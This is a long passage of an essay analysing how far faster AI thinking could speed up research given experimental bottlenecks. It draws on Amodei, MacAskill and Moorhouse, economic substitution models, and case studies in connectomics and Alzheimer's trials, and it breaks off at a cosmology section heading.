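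One way around this is to run every possible follow-up alongside the first experiment, with a version of the second experiment for each possible outcome of the first, a version of the third for each possible outcome of the second, and so on. If every step has two possible outcomes, three steps take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments, and *n* steps take 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty steps take just over a million experiments.

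With Drexler's million simultaneous experiments, a machine that had to cover every possibility could therefore complete about 20 successive steps in the time of one if each step had two possible outcomes, but only six if each had ten. *Think Twice* describes an existing robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical tests at once, enough for ten steps with two outcomes each. A huge increase in throughput therefore reduces waiting time only modestly. Better thinking would increase the gain by ruling out some of the possibilities. A machine that could narrow ten outcomes down to two at every step would cover 20 steps instead of six.

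Some steps cannot start early. A geneticist who needs a mouse's grandchildren has to wait for its children to grow up, however many mice the lab has. Researchers also cannot prepare follow-up experiments for a result that nobody has thought of. Alexander Fleming would not have planned experiments on the mould that eventually led to penicillin before he noticed, in 1928, that it had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes.

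### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with the history of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. They describe it as a case of people repeatedly finding and removing causes of delay. By their account, the planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost 3 billion dollars, but it finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment.

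The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speedup of only 1.15. The pace changed more within the project. If researchers did at least half the work in the last two years, they were then working at least 5.5 times as fast as in the first 11. This was mostly a gain in throughput. Laboratories can read separate pieces of DNA at the same time, so more and better machines helped a great deal. About 8 per cent of the genome remained unread until 2022, including long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together.

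The case supports the claim that people can remove delays when they try. *Think Twice* makes a similar point about the Second World War, when engineers developed radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons within a few years. It guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. The post describes this figure as subjective, and wartime governments were also spending far more on research. Both cases suggest speedups of less than tenfold. A machine with centuries to think between experiments might do much better, but neither case shows by how much.

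### General relativity before the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of thought replacing tests is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say the theory waited eight years for a test on new data. In May 1919, during a total eclipse, British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait did not delay real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. It explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury that Newton's theory could not.

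The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction that was only half the correct value. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. His correction of the prediction helps their case, since he made it by thinking, without any new measurement of starlight.

But the data on Mercury had been slow to collect, and more thinking helps only when somebody has measured the right thing precisely enough. A computational physicist who writes as titotal points out that the discrepancy is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and that astronomers detected it through centuries of precise telescope observations. titotal was answering Yudkowsky's older, bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The force between two apples half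 a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a video of apples contains almost no usable information about how masses attract each other.

A good theorist can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune almost where he said it would be. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times, and astronomers had to look at the sky to learn that it had failed the second time. A better thinker might have doubted Vulcan sooner, but Yudkowsky and Soares's example is easier to judge now that we know which theory succeeded.

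They also mention faster tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. But that test requires satellites and atomic clocks. Nobody had either in 1915, so waiting for the eclipse was much quicker.

### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold is the strongest recent evidence for this view. A protein is a chain of small building blocks that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts many shapes in minutes or hours from the order of the building blocks. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve this problem, and he remembers people telling him that it might be impossible even for a superintelligence. AlphaFold, which is far less intelligent than a superintelligence, solved it within about 12 years.

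*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that nobody could create self-replicating nanobots without focused physical research in leading laboratories. Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have ruled out AlphaFold. His reply is a fair warning against concluding that thought can't solve a problem just because it looks complicated.

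However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured in experiments. Since the early 1970s, laboratories have deposited such structures in a public archive, which held around 194,000 by the early 2020s. The program also compares versions of a protein from different species. Parts of the chain that evolve together often touch in the folded shape, so these comparisons provide further data, in effect produced by evolution. AlphaFold's predictions remain uncertain for some regions of some proteins, and researchers still measure those when the details matter.

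AlphaFold's quick predictions thus depended on data that took decades to collect. A fast thinker could perhaps have built something like AlphaFold much earlier, from fewer structures, and saved laboratories years of work, but not in 1970, when laboratories had measured only a handful of proteins. How much waiting a machine could avoid in another field depends partly on whether a similar archive exists. Nobody can have data on a new drug's effects over 30 years until people have taken it for 30 years, although records of similar drugs might allow a good guess.

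## The view that research speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest case for a speedup that is large but far short of a millionfold. It describes what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doubts that such a system would solve every problem within days, because somebody would still have to build hardware and run biological experiments, but he thinks it equally implausible that it would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct laboratory work as well as analyse the results.

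Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. He lists five things that limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people all take time, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which is also Kelly's example. Some systems are too complex to predict. Human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, rule out some shortcuts. Nobody can break physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light.

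Complexity limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only six weeks.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time. An AI system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. It might help to build the bigger accelerator that physicists lack, or to improve the system of clinical trials. Research would then speed up gradually. If it ran at twice the human pace in the first year, four times in the second, and so on up to twenty times in the tenth, the decade would bring 110 years of progress, only two of them in the first year.

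### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about ten. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. They often come from small projects that nobody expected much of, so money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Many could also have come sooner. By his account, the part of the bacterial immune system used in CRISPR was known in the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

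CRISPR is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Researchers noticed the repeated stretches of bacterial DNA in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups reported that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because other laboratories had sequenced those viruses. An experiment confirmed the link to immunity in 2007. Gene editing with CRISPR came 25 years after the first observation. Better thinkers might have saved years, but researchers spent part of that time collecting data.

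Faster thinking alone could not produce a tenfold gain in biology. By Amdahl's law, thinking 100 times faster speeds up research tenfold only if thinking takes up 91 per cent of a project, and in Blekhman's example, reading and forming hypotheses took up 5 per cent. Amodei is relying instead on many copies working in parallel and on better choices of what to test.

He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, though both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold. Each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat and improve experiments some minimum number of times, so a single year may be too short however many experiments run in parallel.

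Suppose every major discovery takes ten months of experiments, and a century of biology consists of 100 discoveries in ten separate chains of ten, where each discovery depends on the one before it. With enough laboratories, all ten chains could run at once and finish in 100 months, a little over eight years. Adding more laboratories could not bring that down to one year, but it could allow a hundred chains to run in the same eight years and produce 1,000 discoveries. That might still fall short of 1,000 years of progress, since a discovery that people would have made in the year 3000 probably depends on far more than nine earlier ones.

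Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a new drug. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. He also thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. Moderna's trial could not have met that target as designed, because it required a month between doses and two months of follow-up.

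Some results would take even longer to confirm. Amodei thinks AI might help to double the human lifespan, but concedes in a footnote that people may not know within the 5 to 10 years whether they have succeeded. He hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements that would show how fast a body is aging without researchers having to wait decades. As with antibodies in vaccine trials, researchers would first have to show that the biomarkers predict the outcome that matters, in this case how long people live.

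*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the speed of 10 to 100 times human and the caution that the physical world may limit it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". But it puts more emphasis on AI that builds better AI. In 2024 Amodei expected this to matter less than people might imagine, but in 2026 he wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years. That would bring powerful AI sooner, but his five limits would still apply.

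### A century of technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade, and then ask whether AI could supply it. Their formula is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses a λ of 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so 100 times the effort gives only about 32 times the progress. It uses a β of 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

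In their baseline, research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent. To make technology improve ten times as fast, effort first has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace, since researchers are using up the easy ideas ten times as quickly. Over ten years this growth multiplies effort by another 29, so the total increase is about 620-fold.

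MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity stops companies from using more computing power to train models, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of improving its own software. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human research effort. After a decade it is about ten million times as large, and the formula then gives more than 300 years of progress.

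The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They point out that progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. If experiments were scarce, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful ones, and people would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, which robots could later run. AI researchers could also train in ways people can't, such as by studying a new area of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years. To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the increase in effort required from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold,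 which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario supplies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show in a footnote, prompted by Phil Trammell, that the forecast is sensitive to the formula. Suppose that AI researchers do the parallel work first, until almost nothing is left except experiments that must follow one another. They model this with a rule that each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate of technology. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. That is above the 15 per cent needed for a century of progress in a decade, but they admit it is close enough that "the case no longer seems clear", especially as this rule ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find.

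### How easily thinking replaces experiments

The formulas disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments. If the cheapest way to do the same research now uses 0.5 per cent more thinking per experiment, the elasticity is 0.5. A standard formula for output is

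Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the research done per year, *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* is the number of experiments, and *a* is the weight of thinking, between 0 and 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. The table shows what happens when thinking increases and experiments don't.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with a million times the thinking |
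|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 7.5 | 88 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 |

At an elasticity of 2, for example, ρ is 0.5 and the square root of a million is 1,000, so output is (500 + 0.5)², or about 250,000. At an elasticity of exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula divides by zero, but its limit as ρ approaches 0 is L^a × K^(1−a), which here is the square root of a million, or 1,000.

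Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0.5. With ρ = −1 and *K* = 1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a))

which is Amdahl's law with *a* in place of the thinking share *p* and *L* in place of the thinking speedup *s*. It describes a project whose experiments stay the same. A higher elasticity describes researchers who can replace experiments with simulations, old data or better planning. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking is useless, as when researchers already do all their thinking while experiments run.

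With a millionfold increase in thinking, tenfold to hundredfold research speedups correspond to elasticities between about 0.75 and 0.9. In this range, it matters whether the machine thinks a hundred or a million times faster than a person, whereas under Amdahl's law it hardly does.

To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them and thinking, and give thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending. With no additional experiments, the increase in thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade then rises from about 620-fold to 7,400-fold, which is within their round figure of 10,000. If the elasticity were 0.5, however, no amount of thinking would be enough on its own, because it could raise research effort at most 3.3-fold (1/0.3) and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. Even with unlimited thinking, a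 century of progress in a decade would take almost 190 times as many experiments a year by the end of the decade. Economists' estimates of the elasticity for AI research conflict, and the elasticity may well differ in other fields.

### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect a low elasticity. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation on a grid of numbers, very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*.

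Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, where the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, making software infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2 per cent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely is perhaps a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise total output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and multiply it by 3.4 at 0.75.

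As evidence, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of American business income that goes to computers. It peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If the elasticity is below one, the share should fall as computing power grows, because the price of computing falls faster than its quantity rises.

In their simulations, AI that continues the historical pattern of automation raises economic growth to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, and could eventually do every task, growth would explode around 2060, but only once the last weak links had gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come much sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per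 cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The disagreement is mainly about dates, because the model itself allows very fast growth if machines soon do the physical work too.

Weak links also undermine the argument that progress is an average across fields. Faster progress in mathematics won't help patients much if they are waiting for a drug trial to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem when they note in a footnote that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive.

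Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), applies similar reasoning to research alone in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and quantifies Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence. If AI and other machines get 1 per cent better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of the research budget. If their share is a fifth, progress speeds up by 0.2 per cent. As the machines improve, their share falls, and so does the gain from the next improvement.

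His model also shows how a laboratory could get past Amdahl's limit. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks at almost no cost, and the elasticity is 0.5. If the other tasks get the same resources as before, research goes twice as fast. If the laboratory spends its savings on those tasks, they get twice the resources and research goes four times as fast. When AI takes over 90 per cent of the tasks, spending the savings this way turns a tenfold gain into a hundredfold one. However, the extra money would mostly increase throughput rather than reduce latency.

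### Minds far beyond human level

In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei seems to assume there will be a million AI systems, only slightly smarter than the best humans, for the whole 5 to 10 years. The commenter expected the systems to become far smarter and more numerous. Because AI would put more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation has so far spent on any topic, the commenter doubted that anyone could rule out ways round the bottlenecks. Another commenter argued that using humanlike robots instead of people to run experiments could by itself speed them up at least tenfold.

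Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks other factors will eventually limit what it can achieve. In the table's terms, he assumes an elasticity below one. His critics in effect argue that the elasticity would rise, because a much better thinker would find substitutes for experiments that a merely faster one would miss. The history of science offers little evidence on this, because no scientist has been that much better than the rest.

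An Anthropic employee replied in the same discussion that much faster change was plausible, but that humanity as a whole probably wouldn't want it. The employee gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance of advances such as nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) within those 5 to 10 years. Amodei likewise writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb. His forecast therefore partly reflects what people would accept, and research might be able to go faster.

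### Data and institutions

Amodei reports a common complaint among biologists that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more or better data. He replies that he is imagining a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new instruments. This answers the complaint where the obstacle is a poor method of measurement, but it helps less where researchers must wait for a drug's long-term effects to appear.

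Institutions can also keep new ideas from being used. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that ideas will keep facing barriers to implementation, even with a "country of geniuses", Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. Amodei includes such barriers among his limits, and gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have. He is more hopeful about medicine, because people generally use new drugs once they are developed.

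As an example of institutional delay, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the pandemic the FDA held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. They also argue that slow permits for factories would become very costly during an industrial boom, and that a single country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. The same competition might push governments to speed up medical approvals. They could shorten the 15 days' notice more easily than the two months of safety data, which regulators could skip only by accepting more risk.

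## Neuroscience: how much of the work is waiting for tissue, microscopes and patients

Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up neuroscience about tenfold, like the rest of biology. Researchers who map the connections between a brain's nerve cells, or *neurons*, have published enough dates and working hours to test that figure on their own field. A neuron sends signals along a long, thin fibre called the axon, which connects to other cells at synapses. A map of all the neurons and synapses in a brain is a *connectome*.

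### One cubic millimetre of mouse brain

The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mouse was born on 19 December 2017, from a strain whose neurons light up when they are active. When it was 64 days old, researchers operated to fit a glass window over its brain. From day 75 to day 80 it watched videos while a microscope recorded its neurons, and on day 87 the researchers killed it and preserved the brain. They had operated on 31 mice and kept eight as candidates, but sliced the brain of only one.

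Researchers stained the tissue with heavy metals, soaked it in resin in five steps of at least 24 hours each, and hardened it in an oven for four days. A machine then cut the block into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it began to lose slices. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices.

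Software lined up the images, traced the outlines of the cells and found 524 million synapses. It also wrongly joined parts of different cells and broke single cells into fragments. People have been correcting these mistakes ever since, a job called *proofreading*, and by 16 September 2024 the map included 1,046,656 corrections.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Raising the mouse | 64 days |
| Operation to end of recordings and scans | 23 days |
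| Preparing the tissue | at least 10 days |
| Cutting | 12 days |
| Imaging | about 180 days |
| **Total** | **about 289 days** |

2,463 days passed between the mouse's birth and that count of corrections. If the software, the corrections and all other thinking had taken no time, the same map would have been ready after about 289 days, a research speedup of 8.5. Imaging would have been the slowest step, taking 62 per cent of those 289 days. A machine that thought only 100 times faster than people would have achieved a speedup of 7.9. These figures overstate the speedup, because the 2,174 days counted as thinking also include computing time and the development of new tools. However, laboratories can keep grown mice ready, and leaving out the first 64 days raises the limit to almost 11.

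Better engineering could raise the research speedup further. The microscopes' cameras needed about a tenth of a second per frame, and a slice took up to 5,000 frames, so five microscopes could in principle have captured everything in about one month instead of six. Engineering couldn't save all five months, because the tissue has to move between frames and the researchers repeated images that failed their checks. If it could, the 289 days would shrink to about 140 and the research speedup would be nearly 18.

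### Millions of corrections

The map is far from finished. Of the 84,035 neurons that the project has separated from their neighbours, 1,433 have corrected axons, some more complete than others. Extending axons is the slowest part of proofreading, and a person doing it full-time can make 400 to 600 corrections a week. Software made more than 164,000 of the corrections so far. At 500 a week, the rest of those corrections would have taken one person roughly 35 years.

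Correcting an axon has taken between 100 and 1,000 edits. At that rate, the remaining neurons would need another 330 to 3,300 person-years, or 3 to 33 years for a team of 100. Correction, rather than microscopy, is therefore the slowest step in completely mapping this piece of brain. Instant correction would make the whole project 5 to 43 times faster and remove its largest cost, since Bae and colleagues report that human labour costs more than computing or materials. Proofreaders can correct neighbouring cells in parallel, so a thousand AI proofreaders at human speed would do about as well as one working a thousand times faster.

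Researchers have already mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the map, FlyWire, a connectome of 139,255 neurons. It was built from images that another team had released in 2018, 21 million of them according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Proofreaders made 3,013,513 corrections at an average of 79 seconds each, which adds up to about 33 person-years of work. A machine a million times faster than a person could have made them in four minutes, if the software could supply the images that quickly.

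The machine could also do work that people have given up on. More than half of the receiving ends of the fly's synapses sit on small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the attached share from 44.7 to 50 per cent would require proofreading over 700,000 more fragments. They look to better images and software instead. At 79 seconds a fragment, the proofreading would take about eight person-years, but the machine could do it in less than a minute.

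Some gaps are in the images, because folds hid parts of the mouse tissue from the microscopes and some axons extended beyond the block. Bae and colleagues traced one corrected neuron's 1,412 outgoing synapses and found that a quarter led to loose fragments. A better proofreader could probably attach many of these fragments, but it could only guess at connections that no microscope had imaged.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole mouse brain

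In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced what it called the largest brain map to date, covering a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. A mouse brain fills about 500 cubic millimetres, according to *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP. That is about 540 times the volume of the MICrONS block.

At the MICrONS pace, five microscopes would take about 270 years to photograph a whole mouse brain. Five thousand would take about 100 days, so a rich enough funder could remove most of the wait without any new ideas. Cutting is harder to speed up. A mouse brain is more than a centimetre long, so it must be cut into at least 250,000 slices. A single knife working at the MICrONS pace would need at least 107 days, and probably longer because each slice would be several times wider than those in MICrONS.

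Researchers could saw the brain into slabs and slice the slabs in parallel, at the risk of losing track of fibres where two slabs meet. Slabs would also speed up the chemistry, because stains and resin soak in by diffusion, which takes about four times as long in a piece twice as thick. A fast thinker might find a safer way to divide the brain, but would have to test it on real tissue.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. At 100 to 1,000 edits each, correcting their tracings would take between 280,000 and 2.8 million person-years. IFP's estimate of hundreds of person-years with conventional methods looks much too low unless the tracing software improves a great deal. One machine at a million times human speed would still take 23 to 233 days. At 100 times human speed it would take centuries, although thousands of copies could share the work.

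American funders are paying for the preparations. Google Research says it is part of an attempt to map 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain, in a region that handles memory and navigation. The attempt is one of 11 projects in a $150 million programme run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, lists several projects that are developing electron microscopy for the whole mouse brain. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a grant for one of them from September 2023 to August 2028, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* records, and NIH is funding a centre at Harvard over the same five years.

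In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. IFP thinks new methods could soon reduce that to about $30 million, or 43 cents per neuron. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) also think mouse connectomes could soon be feasible, but that human ones are further off. A human brain is about 2,800 times the size of a mouse's, so imaging one with the five thousand microscopes would take about 750 years.

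### Colour-coded neurons and automatic corrections

Much of IFP's saving would come from a different imaging method, expansion microscopy, in which researchers make the tissue swell until a light microscope can show details that previously needed an electron microscope. They can also give neurons *barcodes*, combinations of proteins that differ from cell to cell. If two fragments carry the same barcode, software can match them even when it can't trace the fibre between them.

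E11 Bio (2024), which is developing one such method, PRISM, expects it to cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold. It says its light microscopes can match the resolution and throughput of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, so the same budget would buy ten times as many. These are a developer's expectations, and a whole brain is a much harder test than a small sample. Barcodes also add a wait, usually of weeks, while living neurons make enough of the new proteins.

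Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program to make corrections automatically, using those that people had made to the male fly's map. They calculate that it would give 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure for a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 fragments by itself, which would have taken a person four years, though this completed only another 1.3 per cent of the fly's connections. The program could learn this only because proofreaders had already done much of the work by hand. The million corrections to the mouse map could be used to train a similar program for mice.

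Many laboratories have to wait just to get access to a suitable microscope. The Transmitter reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the FlyWire images, now wants to run smaller mapping projects for researchers who lack the equipment. That would reduce the wait for access, but imaging each brain would still take as long.

### Growing up, growing old and learning

Extra microscopes don't shorten the time an animal takes to grow up, age or learn a task. A mouse takes about two months to become an adult and 18 months or more to become old. Training a mouse to report what it sees, for example by turning a wheel, usually takes several weeks of daily sessions, and teaching a monkey a difficult task can take a year. Human brains develop over more than two decades. Starting in 2016, the American ABCD study enrolled nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10, and it is following them for ten years.

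Planning can eliminate some of these waits. A laboratory that keeps old mice in stock can begin an experiment on ageing tomorrow, and machines can train many mice at once, day and night. But researchers who want to treat mice from youth and see how their brains age must still wait for the mice to grow old, and those studying how the brain changes during learning can't skip the training.

Another way to save time is to study an animal with a shorter life. The African turquoise killifish grows old within about six months, so researchers can test several ideas about the ageing brain in the time that one would take in mice. They then have to test which results hold in mammals, and must wait for those animals to age.

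### Trials in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease destroys memory over years, so a trial has to run long enough for treated and untreated patients to differ. Clarity AD, the main trial of the drug lecanemab, gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Enrolment took two years and ended in March 2021, so the last patients were due to finish in September 2022. The drug's developer announced the result that same month, so instant analysis would have saved hardly any time. On an 18-point scale of symptoms, the placebo group had worsened by 1.66 points and the treated group by 1.21, or 27 per cent less.

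Enrolling more patients could shorten the 18 months, but the number needed rises steeply. If the benefit builds up steadily, it would be half as large after nine months, and detecting it would take four times as many people, or about 7,200. A trial of four and a half months would need nearly 29,000. A larger trial would also take longer to fill unless many more clinics joined.

A better drug would help much more. If a drug stopped the decline completely, the gap between the groups would grow 3.7 times as fast as it did with lecanemab. A trial of the same 1,795 people would then show the difference as clearly in about five months. Amodei makes this argument about drug trials, and it is the best reason to expect that a very capable AI system could shorten them. The system would still have to find such a drug, and a five-month trial could miss harm that appears in the second year.

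Trials in healthy people take longer still. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid starts to build up in the brain 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, so doctors would like to treat people before they fall ill. The A4 study tested the drug solanezumab in 1,169 older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Each took the drug or a placebo for about four and a half years. The first participant joined in 2014, and the researchers announced in 2023 that the drug had not slowed cognitive decline.

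Amyloid could serve as an early marker, since brain scans show whether a drug is removing it long before any difference in patients' memory could appear. The FDA gave lecanemab provisional approval in January 2023 on that basis, and full approval six months later based on the Clarity AD trial. But an earlier drug, verubecestat, cut amyloid protein in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent and did not slow the disease. In people with the earliest symptoms, it made some test scores worse. So even if a slow trial has supported a marker for one kind of drug, the marker may be misleading for another.

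Blood tests have brought a more modest gain. They can now identify people who probably have amyloid in their brains, so a trial needs fewer expensive scans to find volunteers. This speeds up enrolment, which took longer than the treatment in Clarity AD.

### Models that stand in for a mouse

For some questions, a computer model can already replace the living animal. Bae and colleagues describe a neural network that learned from recordings of several mice to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to video. It also predicted their responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were unlike the videos in its training data, and the researchers confirmed those predictions in living mice. They then fitted the network to the MICrONS mouse. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the recordings from that mouse covered more than 70,000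 neurons over 14 sessions, each with about 84 minutes of video, or about 20 hours in total.

That mouse died in March 2018, but researchers can still show its model a new video and see how its neurons would probably have responded. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* uses such a network to work out what each recorded neuron responds to. Combining those results with the wiring showed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across different visual areas. A fast thinker could try millions of videos on the model, then show living mice only the few that would best tell two theories apart. Thinking and computing can clearly replace some experiments here, which should raise the elasticity of substitution for this kind of question.

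The savings depend on what the recordings contain. Most of the MICrONS sessions recorded each neuron about six times a second, but a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the data can't show exactly when impulses occurred. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every impulse from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They add that watching a brain is often not enough to determine the details of a model. Researchers also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes, which requires more experiments on living animals.

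Researchers can learn more from existing data on flies than on mice. Flies share the same types of neuron, with similar connections and functions, so a map of one fly's brain is useful for studying others. Researchers have already used the FlyWire map to build simulations that predict how neurons respond to taste. In a mouse, neurons of the same type usually respond to different things, which is why the MICrONS team needed recordings and wiring from the same animal. Their model describes the visual cortex of a healthy mouse at 11 weeks old. To learn how the same neurons respond at two years, researchers would have to keep a mouse to that age and record them.

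## Cosmology: collecting light and running simulations

Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, so they observe and simulate it. A fast-thinking AI might avoid waiting for a new telescope by finding the answer in old observations, or by using a simulation in place of observations that nobody has made.

### How long it takes to collect light

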